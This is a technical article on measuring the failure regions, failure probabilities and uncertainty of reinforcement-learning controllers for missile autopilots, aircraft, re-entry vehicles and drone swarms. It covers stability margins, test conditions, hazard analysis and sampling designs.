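# Measuring the performance limits and uncertainty of reinforcement learning controllers in missile guidance, flight control and swarm motion planning

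## Reinforcement learning controllers and why their limits are hard to state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Aerospace engineers use it to produce controllers, which are functions that take measurements such as speed, attitude and rotation rate and return commands to control surfaces, thrusters or motors. The trained function, usually a neural network, is called the policy. Researchers have trained policies for business jets, re-entry vehicles, quadrotors and missile autopilots, often only in simulation. Anyone who wants to fly such a policy needs to know the conditions under which it stops working, but training does not identify them.

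### How a policy learns and how it runs

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian et al., 2022) sets out the standard formulation, which consists of sets of states and actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much distant rewards count relative to near ones. At each step the policy receives an observation and returns an action. The simulator then moves the vehicle forward a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over a rollout, which is one complete run from a start condition to an end.

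For example, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a policy to control the attitude of a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*. The policy receives nine numbers: the errors in sideslip, pitch and roll angle, the three current control inputs, and the three rotation rates. It returns small changes to the elevator, ailerons and rudder a hundred times a second. The reward is a penalty that grows with the angle errors. The actions are close to random at first, and the algorithm gradually adjusts the network to favour actions that lead to smaller penalties. The learning curve flattened after 500 rollouts of 20 seconds, or a million steps in total. Dally and van Kampen kept the weights fixed for the tests that followed.

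From then on the policy runs in closed loop, meaning each command changes the state of the vehicle and therefore what the policy receives next. If a flight controller moves the elevator too far, the error affects the state it has to control a hundredth of a second later, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next.

### What the policy has to do

Missile guidance steers an interceptor towards a moving target, usually with two layers of control. A guidance law uses the relative motion of the two vehicles to calculate how hard the interceptor should turn, and an autopilot moves the fins to produce that sideways acceleration. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (Shin, He and Tsourdos, 2019) applies learning to the autopilot, which must follow acceleration commands quickly and without oscillation. Testing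 is difficult because engagements are short and allow no second attempt, and because some airframes are statically unstable, so a small deviation grows by itself unless the controller acts.

In flight control, the policy holds or changes an aircraft's attitude and altitude despite gusts, sensor noise, ice or a jammed rudder. The vehicle's response to its controls may also change greatly during one flight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated descent from 93 to 10 kilometres, during which speed falls from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second and dynamic pressure ranges from 50 to 5,825 pascals. The force from a deflected flap depends on dynamic pressure, so the same deflection can have a hundred times the effect at one point of the trajectory as at another.

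In swarm motion planning, a group of vehicles must reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. Razzaghi and colleagues describe a popular arrangement in which each vehicle acts only on what it observes locally, but training is centralized because the next state of the group depends on every member's actions. The requirement to avoid collisions applies to the group as a whole, so two drones can each do exactly what training rewarded and still collide.

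### Gain and phase margins

For simpler controllers, engineers have long had a good answer to the question of tolerance. A linear controller's command is proportional to its measurements, so doubling the error doubles the correction. The baseline that Fabisch and colleagues used is typical. It adds three terms, one proportional to the error, one for the error accumulated over time and one for the rate of change. To adjust the strengths of these terms as speed and air pressure change, it interpolates between designs for 21 points along the nominal trajectory.

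Two safety factors describe how wrong the design model may be before such a loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the real vehicle may respond more strongly, or more weakly, than the model. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can absorb, expressed as an angle, where 360° is one full cycle of oscillation. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) calculates both for a loop with the transfer function L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). It multiplies L by a mismatch factor f and finds the smallest departure from f = 1 at which the loop reaches the edge of stability, where 1 + fL(jω) = 0 for some frequency ω. If only the strength of the response changes, this happens at f = 3.6. If only the lag changes, it happens at 29.1°, at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second, which is equivalent to about 0.29 seconds of added delay. Typical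 requirements are 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 45°, so this loop meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

This result requires no flight simulation, and it covers every start state as long as the linear model holds. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) notes that margins are so important in aviation that they are part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations.

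The calculation assumes that the loop is linear and does not change with time, because otherwise the loop has no single frequency response. A neural network's slope varies across its input space. Its correction for a 2° error need not be twice its correction for 1°, and may depend on airspeed in a way that nobody designed. An engineer can approximate the network by a straight line around one flight condition and compute margins there, but the result holds only for small deviations from that condition. A controller interpolated between 21 designs has the same weakness in principle, but its behaviour between the design points follows a known and simple rule.

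The remaining option is to measure the margins by increasing the gain or delay in the simulated loop until the vehicle diverges. Shin and colleagues reported from a numerical stability analysis that their learned autopilot met the usual criteria for both margins. They kept the classical autopilot structure and let the policy set only its gains, which makes the comparison with those criteria more meaningful than it would be for a network that commands the fins directly. Even so, a margin found by simulation is established only for the conditions simulated.

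Good gain and phase margins can also be misleading. Seiler and colleagues describe a loop with 45° of phase margin and an allowed gain range of 0.2 to 2.1 that a small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise. They warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers, which includes reinforcement learning, may improve both classical margins while reducing robustness to such combined changes. The disk margin measures this robustness by letting gain and phase vary together. Junnarkar and colleagues trained networks with a guaranteed disk margin by alternating between a step that improves the reward and a step that moves the network to the nearest version whose margin they can certify. Their guarantee requires a linear vehicle model, with any uncertain or nonlinear parts inside stated bounds, and they demonstrated the method on a simulated flexible rod on a cart, a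 very different system from a vehicle in hypersonic descent.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Small errors build up in a closed loop. Suppose a policy is wrong by 0.01° at every step, always in the same direction, and the vehicle multiplies its existing deviation by a factor a before the next step. If a = 0.9, the deviation settles at 0.1°. If a = 1, it reaches 1° after a hundred steps, or one second of flight at the Citation controller's rate. If a = 1.05, it reaches 26° in the same time. The policy and its error are identical in all three cases, so measuring the network alone could not distinguish them. In practice, the error at each step can also grow, because a vehicle that drifts from its usual states gives the network inputs that were rare in training.

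The reward used in training also differs from the requirement the controller must meet. Fabisch and colleagues ended a rollout whenever an angle left its safe range, and noted that a reward consisting only of penalties encourages this kind of failure. To take invented numbers, a vehicle that tumbles after ten steps at a penalty of 1 per step loses 10 points, while one that flies a thousand steps with small errors at 0.05 per step loses 50. They replaced the penalty with a reward that never falls below 0.001. Less drastic mismatches are common. Dally and van Kampen capped their altitude penalty, so every error beyond 240 metres receives the same penalty. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, explain why designers accept such substitutes: a plain success rate gives the training algorithm too little information early on, when nearly every attempt fails, so designers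 add terms that guide it. A high final reward therefore shows that the policy does well on the substitute, but not that it meets the requirement.

The limits are also hard to state because there are too many cases to test. The operating conditions, meaning the start states, disturbances, faults and surroundings under which the controller is meant to work, form a space with one dimension per factor. Testing every combination of six factors at ten levels each takes a million rollouts, or just under twelve days at one second of computing per rollout. Fabisch and colleagues varied eight factors (the mass, six numbers that describe how the mass is distributed, and the speed of the flap actuators). At ten levels each, these would require a hundred million rollouts and more than three years. They sensibly tested 100 random combinations instead, but this left nearly all of the space untested. A disturbance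 that changes during flight adds far more cases. A gust with ten possible strengths at each of a hundred moments has 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

Results also vary from one training run to the next. The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.0016. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), which used 40 seeds, reports that on some tasks most of the variation comes from a few runs that learn nothing. Dally and van Kampen encountered the same instability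 and repeated the training until they had a satisfactory policy.

This evidence is old for this field, and newer results are more encouraging. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes 1,000 training runs, each for a different quadrotor, all of which converged to good policies. Fabisch and colleagues trained their pure reinforcement learning controller with three seeds, picked the best saved version from each run, and found that the three completed 100, 99 and 98 per cent of the test flights. Controllers with similar success rates can still differ in other ways. The bank-angle error that each of the three exceeded in only 5 per cent of cases was 1.63°, 1.82° and 0.98°. A test result applies to only one set of weights, so if a manufacturer retrains the network, the old test report does not describe the new controller.

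Controllers also face distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. In *Designing a Robust Low-Level Agnostic Controller for a Quadrotor* (2022), none of the policies from ten training runs under fixed conditions could finish a payload pick-up course once the testers added disturbances. Fabisch and colleagues first trained with a constant starting attitude. Their policies beat the classical baseline from that attitude but did much worse than it from others, and the researchers concluded that they could not guarantee stability without explicit testing, even close to the nominal start. The common remedy is to vary the conditions at random during training. This worked well here, but it only widens the range of conditions that training covers, and somebody still has to choose that range.

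Finally, other vehicles react to the controller. Razzaghi and colleagues note that when several policies learn at once, each policy's environment appears to change because it includes the other policies. For example, two drones that meet in a corridor may have learned to pass on the right. If a software update makes one pass on the left, the other will fail even though its own weights have not changed. The same problem arises for an interceptor whose target responds to being chased. An opponent's behaviour depends on what the controller does, unlike wind, which has a measurable distribution that does not depend on the controller.

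### Where it fails, how often, and how uncertain one command is

Much confusion in this field comes from using evidence about where a controller fails to answer how often it fails, or the reverse. The failure region is the set of operating conditions under which the controller fails, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The failure probability also depends on how likely each condition is. It is the chance that a rollout fails when its conditions come from a stated distribution, and it is meaningless without that distribution. For example, suppose a controller fails in every crosswind above 20 metres per second and never otherwise. It fails on 0.1 per cent of flights at a site where one flight in a thousand meets such a wind, and on 5 per cent at a site where one in twenty does, although the failure region is the same at both.

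The classical re-entry baseline illustrates both quantities. It completed 79 of the 100 random test flights, and its failures were concentrated where the flap actuators were slow and where the vehicle's axes of inertia were badly misaligned. The 79 per cent success rate applies to test conditions drawn uniformly from the chosen ranges. If slow actuators are rare in service, the real success rate is higher, but a flight with slow actuators is still just as likely to fail.

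*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) states which question it addresses, which not all studies do. It reports 1,000 simulated flights from random starting speeds, angles and rotation rates, all with the same target angle of attack, and describes them as an empirical check over the tested starts, not a formal analysis of model errors or disturbances. These flights can support an estimate of how often the controller succeeds or fails within those ranges, but they cannot rule out failures from starting conditions between those tested.

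The uncertainty of a single output concerns one moment of one flight. If the network returns an elevator command of 2.3°, for example, that command may be well founded, or it may be an extrapolation from states that rarely appeared in training. Even a policy with a failure probability of one in a million may be very unreliable at that moment, and this can't be detected from its average failure rate.

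Some policies return a spread with each command, which describes how much the policy varies its actions rather than how likely the command is to be right. In the method that Dally and van Kampen used, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action. The training objective includes a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring, so the standard deviation reflects that bonus as well as the rewards. At test time they switched the randomness off and used only the mean. A wide spread may mean that several actions would work equally well, and a badly wrong command can still have a narrow spread.

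Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that more data cannot remove, such as gusts and sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a state was rarely seen in training or the vehicle model is inaccurate. More training or better measurements reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the only way to handle gusts is to give the controller spare margin. If a policy assigns similar probabilities to two commands, another million rollouts might resolve the ambiguity when the cause is an iced wing that was missing from training, but not when the cause is sensor noise.

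The line between epistemic uncertainty and chance is less clean than the definitions suggest. Fabisch and colleagues drew the mass of their vehicle at random between 1,312 and 1,968 kilograms. A vehicle has one mass on any given day, and weighing it would reveal that mass, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Drawing the mass at random treats this ignorance as chance, which is convenient for training. But the resulting success rate is an average over hypothetical vehicles, so it gives little information about how the controller will perform on a particular one.

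### The argument over learned and model-based control

Engineers use learned controllers, even though their limits are hard to state, partly because they need little computation in flight. Model predictive control, a strong alternative, solves an optimisation problem on board at every time step. A learned policy does most of its computation beforehand, during training. The quadrotor network of Kunapuli and colleagues has three layers of 256 units and needs roughly 140,000 multiplications per command, which is a small, fixed load for a modern processor. Engineers also do not have to derive a closed-form formula for the best command. If they can simulate the vehicle, including its nonlinear aerodynamics, they can train a policy in the simulation.

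The Citation controller stayed stable through six failures it had not been trained on, including a rudder jammed at 15° and a 70 per cent loss of aileron effectiveness, although the jammed rudder left a steady roll error of about 15°. In the re-entry study, the pure reinforcement learning controllers, trained under random variation, completed 98 to 100 per cent of the test flights, against 79 per cent for the baseline, and avoided the baseline's worst errors in angle of attack. However, the baseline was usually more accurate, with a median error of 0.05° against 0.10° to 0.12°, and used less control effort.

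Kunapuli and colleagues examined how much of such an advantage is due to learning in quadrotors, and found that earlier comparisons had often favoured the learned controller. They did so either by tuning it on the test task while the classical controller kept general-purpose settings, or by giving only one controller information about the path ahead. When Kunapuli and colleagues used an optimiser to tune the classical controller's eight gains against the same reward as the network, most of the gap disappeared. The classical controller settled with less error, and the learned one recovered faster from a disturbance. The re-entry comparison seems open to a similar objection, since the learned controllers were trained on varied masses and inertias while the baseline's gains came from models along the nominal trajectory. A baseline tuned for the whole range might well have scored above 79 per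 cent.

Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental challenge in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*. They argue that when a nominal model of the aircraft exists, having a network learn the basic control task "adds an unnecessary learning problem", because an engineer can design a stabilising controller directly from the model. They use that controller for the basic task and use learning only to correct for the difference between the model and the real aircraft. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) similarly adds a network to a conventional feedback controller for quadrotors, and claims that the combination keeps the conventional controller's stability guarantees.

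This division of labour is attractive to anyone who has to establish limits, because theory already exists for part of the system. But it can reduce performance, as the re-entry study shows. A hybrid in which the policy could only halve or double the baseline's gains learned more steadily and coped with unfamiliar starting attitudes almost as well as the baseline, but its peak performance was somewhat lower. Another hybrid, which added the network's command to the baseline's, completed 93 to 94 per cent of the test flights, fewer than the networks that flew alone, apparently because the baseline limited it. The argument for hybrids is also weaker where the model is poor, which is often where people turn to learning.

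On balance, the case for model-based control is stronger for a conventional aircraft with good aerodynamic data, though Raguse and colleagues have so far shown their design in only one simulated scenario. That scenario also shows how a protective filter can disrupt a learning component. Their filter overrides commands that would take the aircraft past its attitude limits. When they removed the signal that accounts for these overrides in the learning component's reference model, the component compensated for the overrides as if they were modelling errors, and its correction parameters grew until they hit their bounds.

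## Defining failure and the conditions to be tested

Before measuring a failure region or a failure probability, a tester has to decide which rollouts count as failures and which conditions to test. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, lists what a tester has to identify for any system: its tasks, measurable outcomes for those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and test points that support conclusions about performance across those conditions. The same list applies to a learned controller, but the tester has to supply the limits and conditions because no engineer designed the controller around stated ones.

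### Several limits that must all hold

A failure condition is a stated test that each rollout either passes or fails, and it is separate from the training reward. For a flight controller it usually needs more than one limit. Take a small fixed-wing aircraft that has to follow a figure-of-eight path at 21 metres per second. A flight might pass only if:

- its distance from the path never exceeds 25 metres;
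- its load factor, which is lift divided by weight, never exceeds 3;
- no control surface spends more than 1 per cent of the flight at its mechanical stop.

The path limit keeps the aircraft clear of obstacles, and the load limit protects the wing. The actuator limit matters because a rudder at its stop cannot move further to counter the next gust.

The speed and the 25-metre limit come from *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026), where the simulator ended a training flight when the error grew that large. The other two limits are illustrative, but they still have to suit the task. The tightest turns on those paths have a radius of 50 metres and require a load factor of about 1.3 in level flight, so every controller would fail a limit of 1.2. An actuator saturation limit of 1 per cent would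 separate the two controllers compared in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025). Saturation rarely exceeded 0.02 per cent with the learned policy, but reached about 2 per cent on the rudder with the conventional controller.

Three invented flights show how the limits interact:

| Flight | Largest path error | Largest load factor | Time at a stop | Result |
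|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 m | 2.1 | 0.2% | Pass |
| B | 9 m | 3.4 | 0.1% | Fail |
| C | 6 m | 1.9 | 1.8% | Fail |

Flight C fails even though it follows the path best. To measure how close a flight came to failing, testers usually express each result as a fraction of its limit, subtract that fraction from 1, and keep the smallest of the three values. Flight A scores 0.30 because its load factor reached 70 per cent of the limit. A negative score means failure, so flights B (−0.13) and C (−0.8) both fail.

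The share of flights in which every limit holds has to be counted directly, because the pass rates for the individual limits only give a range for it. Suppose each of three limits holds in 90 per cent of flights. Multiplying the rates gives 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, but this assumes that the failures are independent. If strong gusts break all three limits in the same flights, 90 per cent of flights pass. If no flight breaks more than one limit, only 70 per cent pass. This can easily happen when there is a trade-off between limits, for example when a policy overloads the wing in flights where it holds the path tightly and drifts wide in flights where it turns gently. In general, for k limits with pass rates p₁ to pₖ, the joint pass rate lies between p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1), or zero if that is negative, and the smallest of the individual rates.

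In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest, and required it to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 flights past a single tree without wind, the policy had a success rate of 100 per cent because it reached the far side every time, but it also broke the separation limit. The success rate was 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with their own separation requirement, although they proposed changing the reward so that the policy would respect that requirement.

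The written condition must count a flight as a failure if the simulator stops it early because the aircraft has tumbled. Dropping such flights would leave an average over only those that survived. For a swarm, the condition must also state whether it applies to each drone or to the whole group, because the two pass rates can differ greatly.

### Listing the operating conditions

Regulators call the conditions under which a system is supposed to work its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which covers environment, geography and time of day. It notes that engineers can write such conditions as constraints on position, velocity and weather, but warns that people use the term both for the conditions they expect and for the narrower set they can specify.

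For a flight controller the list needs at least the start state, sensor and actuator errors, faults, weather, and errors in the vehicle model. Two of the studies above cover these as follows:

| Factor | Marquis and Farhood | Senczyszyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task or start | Figure-of-eight paths with level, climbing or descending turns | Fixed distance from one tree or a cluster of three |
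| Sensors | Random noise on every channel, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s for airspeed | Noise, delay of up to 5 frames, up to half the field of view blocked |
| Actuators and timing | Delay of up to one step (0.04 s) | Noise, lag of up to 5 steps |
| Faults | One aileron or the rudder stuck | No separate entry |
| Weather | Steady wind of 3–5 m/s from any direction, plus gusts | Wind up to 18 m/s, fog |
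| Vehicle model | Bounded errors in six aerodynamic coefficients | No entry |

The drone list in the table omits errors in the vehicle model, and the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees. Neither list gives a range of starting attitudes, although the re-entry policies of Fabisch and colleagues did much worse from attitudes not used in training.

Some conditions are so severe that no controller could cope. Marquis and Farhood limited stuck surfaces to half their maximum deflection because a right aileron stuck at its limit might need constant opposition from the left one, leaving too little control to handle wind. It's reasonable to leave such faults out when comparing two controllers, but an estimate of how often the aircraft will crash should include them, because the aircraft is lost even if no controller could have saved it.

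Testers can fly an ordinary aircraft near the limits of its permitted speeds and loads and infer that it is safe between them, because they have a good model of aerodynamics. Porter and colleagues argue that this inference is not valid for a system whose decisions nobody can explain. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to recognise the edge of a road by the rise in the ground beside it. The car passes every test on roads with kerbs but drives off a cliff, because the ground there drops instead of rising. The test conditions therefore need to include cases that separate cues which normally occur together, as well as extreme values of each factor.

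### From a hazard to a test condition

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes in detail System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a more systematic way to find test conditions than listing them from memory, since such lists tend to contain whatever the simulator already offers. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a destroyed aircraft, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For example, an aircraft being too close to another object on the ground is a hazard, while brake failure is only one possible cause of it. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as a minimum distance, that can be used directly in the failure condition.

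The analyst then draws the control loops and considers how each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, using automatic wheel brakes as the example: the brakes may not engage during the landing roll, may engage during a normal take-off, may engage too late after touchdown, or may release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The last step is to look for what could cause the hazardous control action. Suppose the hazard is deceleration after V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the take-off. The control action that would cause it is automatic braking during a normal take-off. The brake controller is supposed to brake when the crew rejects a take-off, and it can use the angle of the throttle lever as one sign of this. A false throttle reading could therefore trigger the brakes, so the tester should simulate one above V1.

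A system can fail without a broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft that ran off the end of a very wet runway. Its wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the thrust reversers locked. A tester who listed only component failures would have missed this case.

*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a pilot. The hazard is loss of controlled flight, the unsafe action is a pitch-up command at low airspeed, and the condition that makes it likely is the pilot's belief that thrust will increase. A learned policy has no such belief, but it depends on measured airspeed, so a sensor that reads too high could make it pitch up when the aircraft is already slow. The analysis therefore adds a sustained airspeed error to the conditions to be tested, such as a sensor reading 5 metres per second high for the whole flight. The random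 noise in the Marquis and Farhood simulation would not reproduce this error because it averages out over time.

With a neural network, the analyst cannot read the control logic to see why it might issue an unsafe command. Senczyszyn and colleagues replaced this part of the analysis with experiments. They divided the mission into phases, listed the unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance, and examined recorded flights to see when these happened. In a wind of 9 metres per second, the main cause of failure was an avoidance manoeuvre that was too weak or too strong. They acknowledge that the method may not find every scenario. The result also depends on who takes part in the analysis. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which concerns electric aircraft that take off vertically, the reviewers included helicopter pilots, manufacturers and the UK aviation regulator.

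### Probabilities or bounds

STPA is a worst-case method, so it identifies conditions without estimating how often they occur. The tester has to decide whether to assign probabilities to these conditions or only state their limits.

If the probability distribution of the conditions is known, testers can estimate a failure probability. When the conditions fall into groups, this is the chance of meeting each group times the chance of failing in it, summed over all groups. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the chance of meeting each group matters, using the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany,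 the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have obtained that figure by reweighting their results to match the German ratio. Flight testers can do the same if they record a separate failure rate for each group of conditions.

The distribution must also include how the factors depend on each other. Icing requires cold air, so a test that draws ice and temperature independently will include some runs with ice in hot air and too few with ice in freezing cloud. Wiesbrock proposes specifying how often each value of a factor occurs, describing the dependencies as functions, and using an algorithm to compute the joint distribution. His worked example is a railway, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a flight controller.

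Testers often have no data from which to estimate probabilities, particularly for errors in the vehicle model. They can instead specify a bounded set of possible conditions, for example that the true lift coefficient lies within 10 per cent of the modelled one. A proof that covers the set would establish that the controller never fails inside it, however often each condition occurs. Testing can disprove that claim by finding one failure, but a thousand passes do not prove it. Nor does the percentage of passes give a failure probability unless the tester assumes a distribution over the set, and many testers assume a uniform one without saying so.

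A tester can combine the two. If wind is random and the model error θ is known only to lie within bounds, the tester can estimate the failure probability for each value of θ and report the largest. This suits fixed but unknown quantities such as an aircraft's mass.

Marquis and colleagues tested random and adversarial disturbances within the same bounds. They used flight data to limit how far, and how quickly, the aerodynamic coefficients of their simulated aircraft could depart from the model. In one set of 1,000 flights, the departures were random. In another, they were set by a second neural network trained to minimise the controller's reward. Wind and sensor noise were random in both sets. The learned controller's mean path error was 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones, compared with 4.98 and 5.96 metres for a conventional controller.

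The 2.29 metres is a fair estimate of average performance only if real model errors vary as the random ones did. The 2.77 metres shows that the set contains harder disturbances than random draws usually find, but it isn't a worst case, because it is still an average over 1,000 flights. Marquis and colleagues also say that the adversary they used to test learned policies was trained against a conventional controller. An adversary trained against the policy under test might well degrade performance further.

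### What a mean error hides

A mean path error is averaged twice, first over the time steps of each flight and then over all flights. The learned policy with a mean error of 2.29 metres strayed much further at times: its largest error in each flight averaged 6.50 metres, and 8.02 metres under adversarial disturbances. Rare bad flights barely affect the mean. Marquis and colleagues compared training methods using policies with shorter training. The best adversarially trained group had a mean error of 4.21 metres, and the group trained equally long with random disturbances had 4.94 metres. These means differ by only 0.73 metres, but the largest error rarely exceeded 15 metres in the first group and occasionally reached 25 metres in the second.

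Marquis and Farhood published the worst flight next to the averages, which makes their results much more useful. They compared a plain network, which received a description of the fault among its inputs, with networks whose internal parameters a second, smaller network adjusted to suit the fault. In training, a surface could stick at zero, a quarter or half of its maximum deflection in either direction. The first test set of 1,000 flights added intermediate positions. The second introduced faults that the policies had never met, in which a surface moved erratically for 1 to 10 seconds. Rudder faults were the hardest:

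| Policy and rudder fault | Mean error | Average of each flight's largest error | Worst flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, stuck | 4.29 m | 11.60 m | 36.83 m |
| Plain network, oscillating | 30.50 m | 79.41 m | 159.91 m |
| Best adjusted network (FiLM), stuck | 2.56 m | 9.64 m | 21.34 m |
| Best adjusted network (FiLM), oscillating | 7.69 m | 18.70 m | 26.73 m |

Under the 25-metre limit from the earlier example, the plain network fails at least once with a stuck rudder, despite a mean error of 4.29 metres, and the adjusted network fails at least once with an oscillating rudder. The number of failed flights cannot be worked out from the averages. If the flights' largest errors average 18.70 metres, the share of flights above 25 metres could be anything up to 18.70/25, or about 75 per cent. The error on the worst flight does not give a failure rate either, and it tends to grow as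 the number of flights increases. Estimating a failure probability requires a count of the flights that exceeded the limit.

The oscillating faults also combined movement with larger deflections. The surface moved by up to 0.2 of its maximum deflection around a central position of up to 0.5, so it could reach 0.7, beyond anything in training. Some of the plain network's poor performance may therefore come from the larger deflections and not the movement. Testing the two separately would settle this.

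### Common mistakes

The first mistake is to score the controller by its training reward. In both fixed-wing studies, each of the three position errors contributes 0.5·exp(−0.37d) to the reward at every step, where d is the error in metres. At 10 metres this term is only 0.012, out of a maximum tracking reward of 2.4. An error that grows from 10 to 160 metres therefore reduces the position term by only about half a per cent of that maximum, even though it turns a pass into a disastrous failure. A study of automated landing, discussed under failure rates, found a similar gap between reward and safety.

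Testers also often copy the training distribution. Engineers choose training conditions to help the policy learn, so they may leave out impossible cases or include some faults more often than others. Marquis and Farhood trained on aileron faults twice as often as rudder faults because the aircraft has two ailerons, and they suggest that this helps explain why the plain network handled the rudder worse. If they had tested only stuck surfaces, they would have reported that every policy remained stable. Testing under training conditions is still a useful check that learning worked, but the test distribution should be based on the intended use.

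The limits lose much of their value if the tester chooses them after seeing the results. With an oscillating rudder, the worst errors of the two leading adjusted networks were 26.73 and 29.91 metres. Both networks would fail a limit of 25 metres and pass a limit of 30, and either limit would look reasonable in a report. The limit should come from something outside the test, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The tester should write it down before the first run, along with the conditions, the number of flights and how to treat flights that end early. If the limit later turns out to be wrong, the tester can change it, but should report the results under both versions and test the new limit on new flights.

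## Mapping the conditions under which a controller fails

Let X be the set of operating conditions, and for each condition x in X, let ρ(x) be the margin described above, the smallest fraction of any limit that the flight left unused. The failure region is then F = {x ∈ X : ρ(x) < 0}. If the margin varies smoothly, the failure boundary is the set of conditions at which ρ(x) = 0. Each rollout gives the value of ρ at one point, so the tester has to infer the values between points. When gusts or sensor noise are random, the controller can pass one run and fail the next from the same starting condition, so the tester needs several runs per condition and maps a pass rate instead.

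### Four ways to choose the test points

A one-factor sweep is the design that needs the fewest runs. The tester starts from a baseline, moves one factor through its levels, then returns to the baseline before changing the next factor. For k factors at n levels each, this takes 1 + k(n − 1) runs. Six factors at ten levels need 55 runs, while testing every combination would need a million. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) reported results of this kind for their drone. Its success rate fell to 90 per cent with a new type of obstacle and to 55 per cent in heavy wind. When they added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95 per cent.

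From results like these, a developer can see which single change does the most harm, but can't predict how the policy would handle a new obstacle in heavy wind. If the two effects were independent, the original policy would succeed in about half of such flights (0.90 × 0.55). But if avoiding the new obstacle requires a wider turn and the wind prevents wide turns, the policy might fail nearly every time. A one-factor sweep can't distinguish these cases because it never combines the two changes.

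A full grid tests every combination of levels, so it detects interactions between factors. With n levels of each of k factors, it takes nᵏ runs. A grid with ten levels each of gust frequency, delay and payload takes 1,000 runs but tests only ten gust frequencies. If the controller fails only when the gusts match the frequency at which the wing bends, and that frequency lies between two grid levels, all 1,000 runs miss the failure. A grid also locates the failure boundary only to within one grid step.

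With random sampling, the tester draws each condition from a distribution, and the number of runs does not have to grow with the number of factors. The share of runs that fail is a fair estimate of the failure probability under that distribution. But random points leave gaps. If a tester divides a range into ten equal intervals and draws ten values, about 3.5 intervals (10 × 0.9¹⁰) will be empty on average. With 50 values and 50 intervals, about 18 will be empty.

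Latin hypercube sampling removes these gaps for each factor taken separately. For N runs, the tester divides each factor's range into N intervals of equal probability, uses every interval exactly once, and pairs the intervals of different factors at random. Take five runs with a starting altitude between 25 and 35 kilometres and a starting speed between 2.5 and 3.5 kilometres per second, both uniformly distributed. The altitude intervals are 2 kilometres wide and the speed intervals 0.2 kilometres per second. Shuffling the speed intervals into the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 and drawing a random value inside each interval could give this design:

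| Run | Altitude interval (km) | Speed interval (km/s) | Altitude used | Speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–27 | 2.9–3.1 | 26.3 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 27–29 | 3.3–3.5 | 27.5 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 29–31 | 2.5–2.7 | 30.8 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 31–33 | 3.1–3.3 | 31.6 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 33–35 | 2.7–2.9 | 34.1 | 2.75 |

Five runs cover the whole range of both factors. If the controller fails at every altitude above 33 kilometres, one of them is certain to fall in that range, whereas five independent random runs would all miss it about a third of the time.

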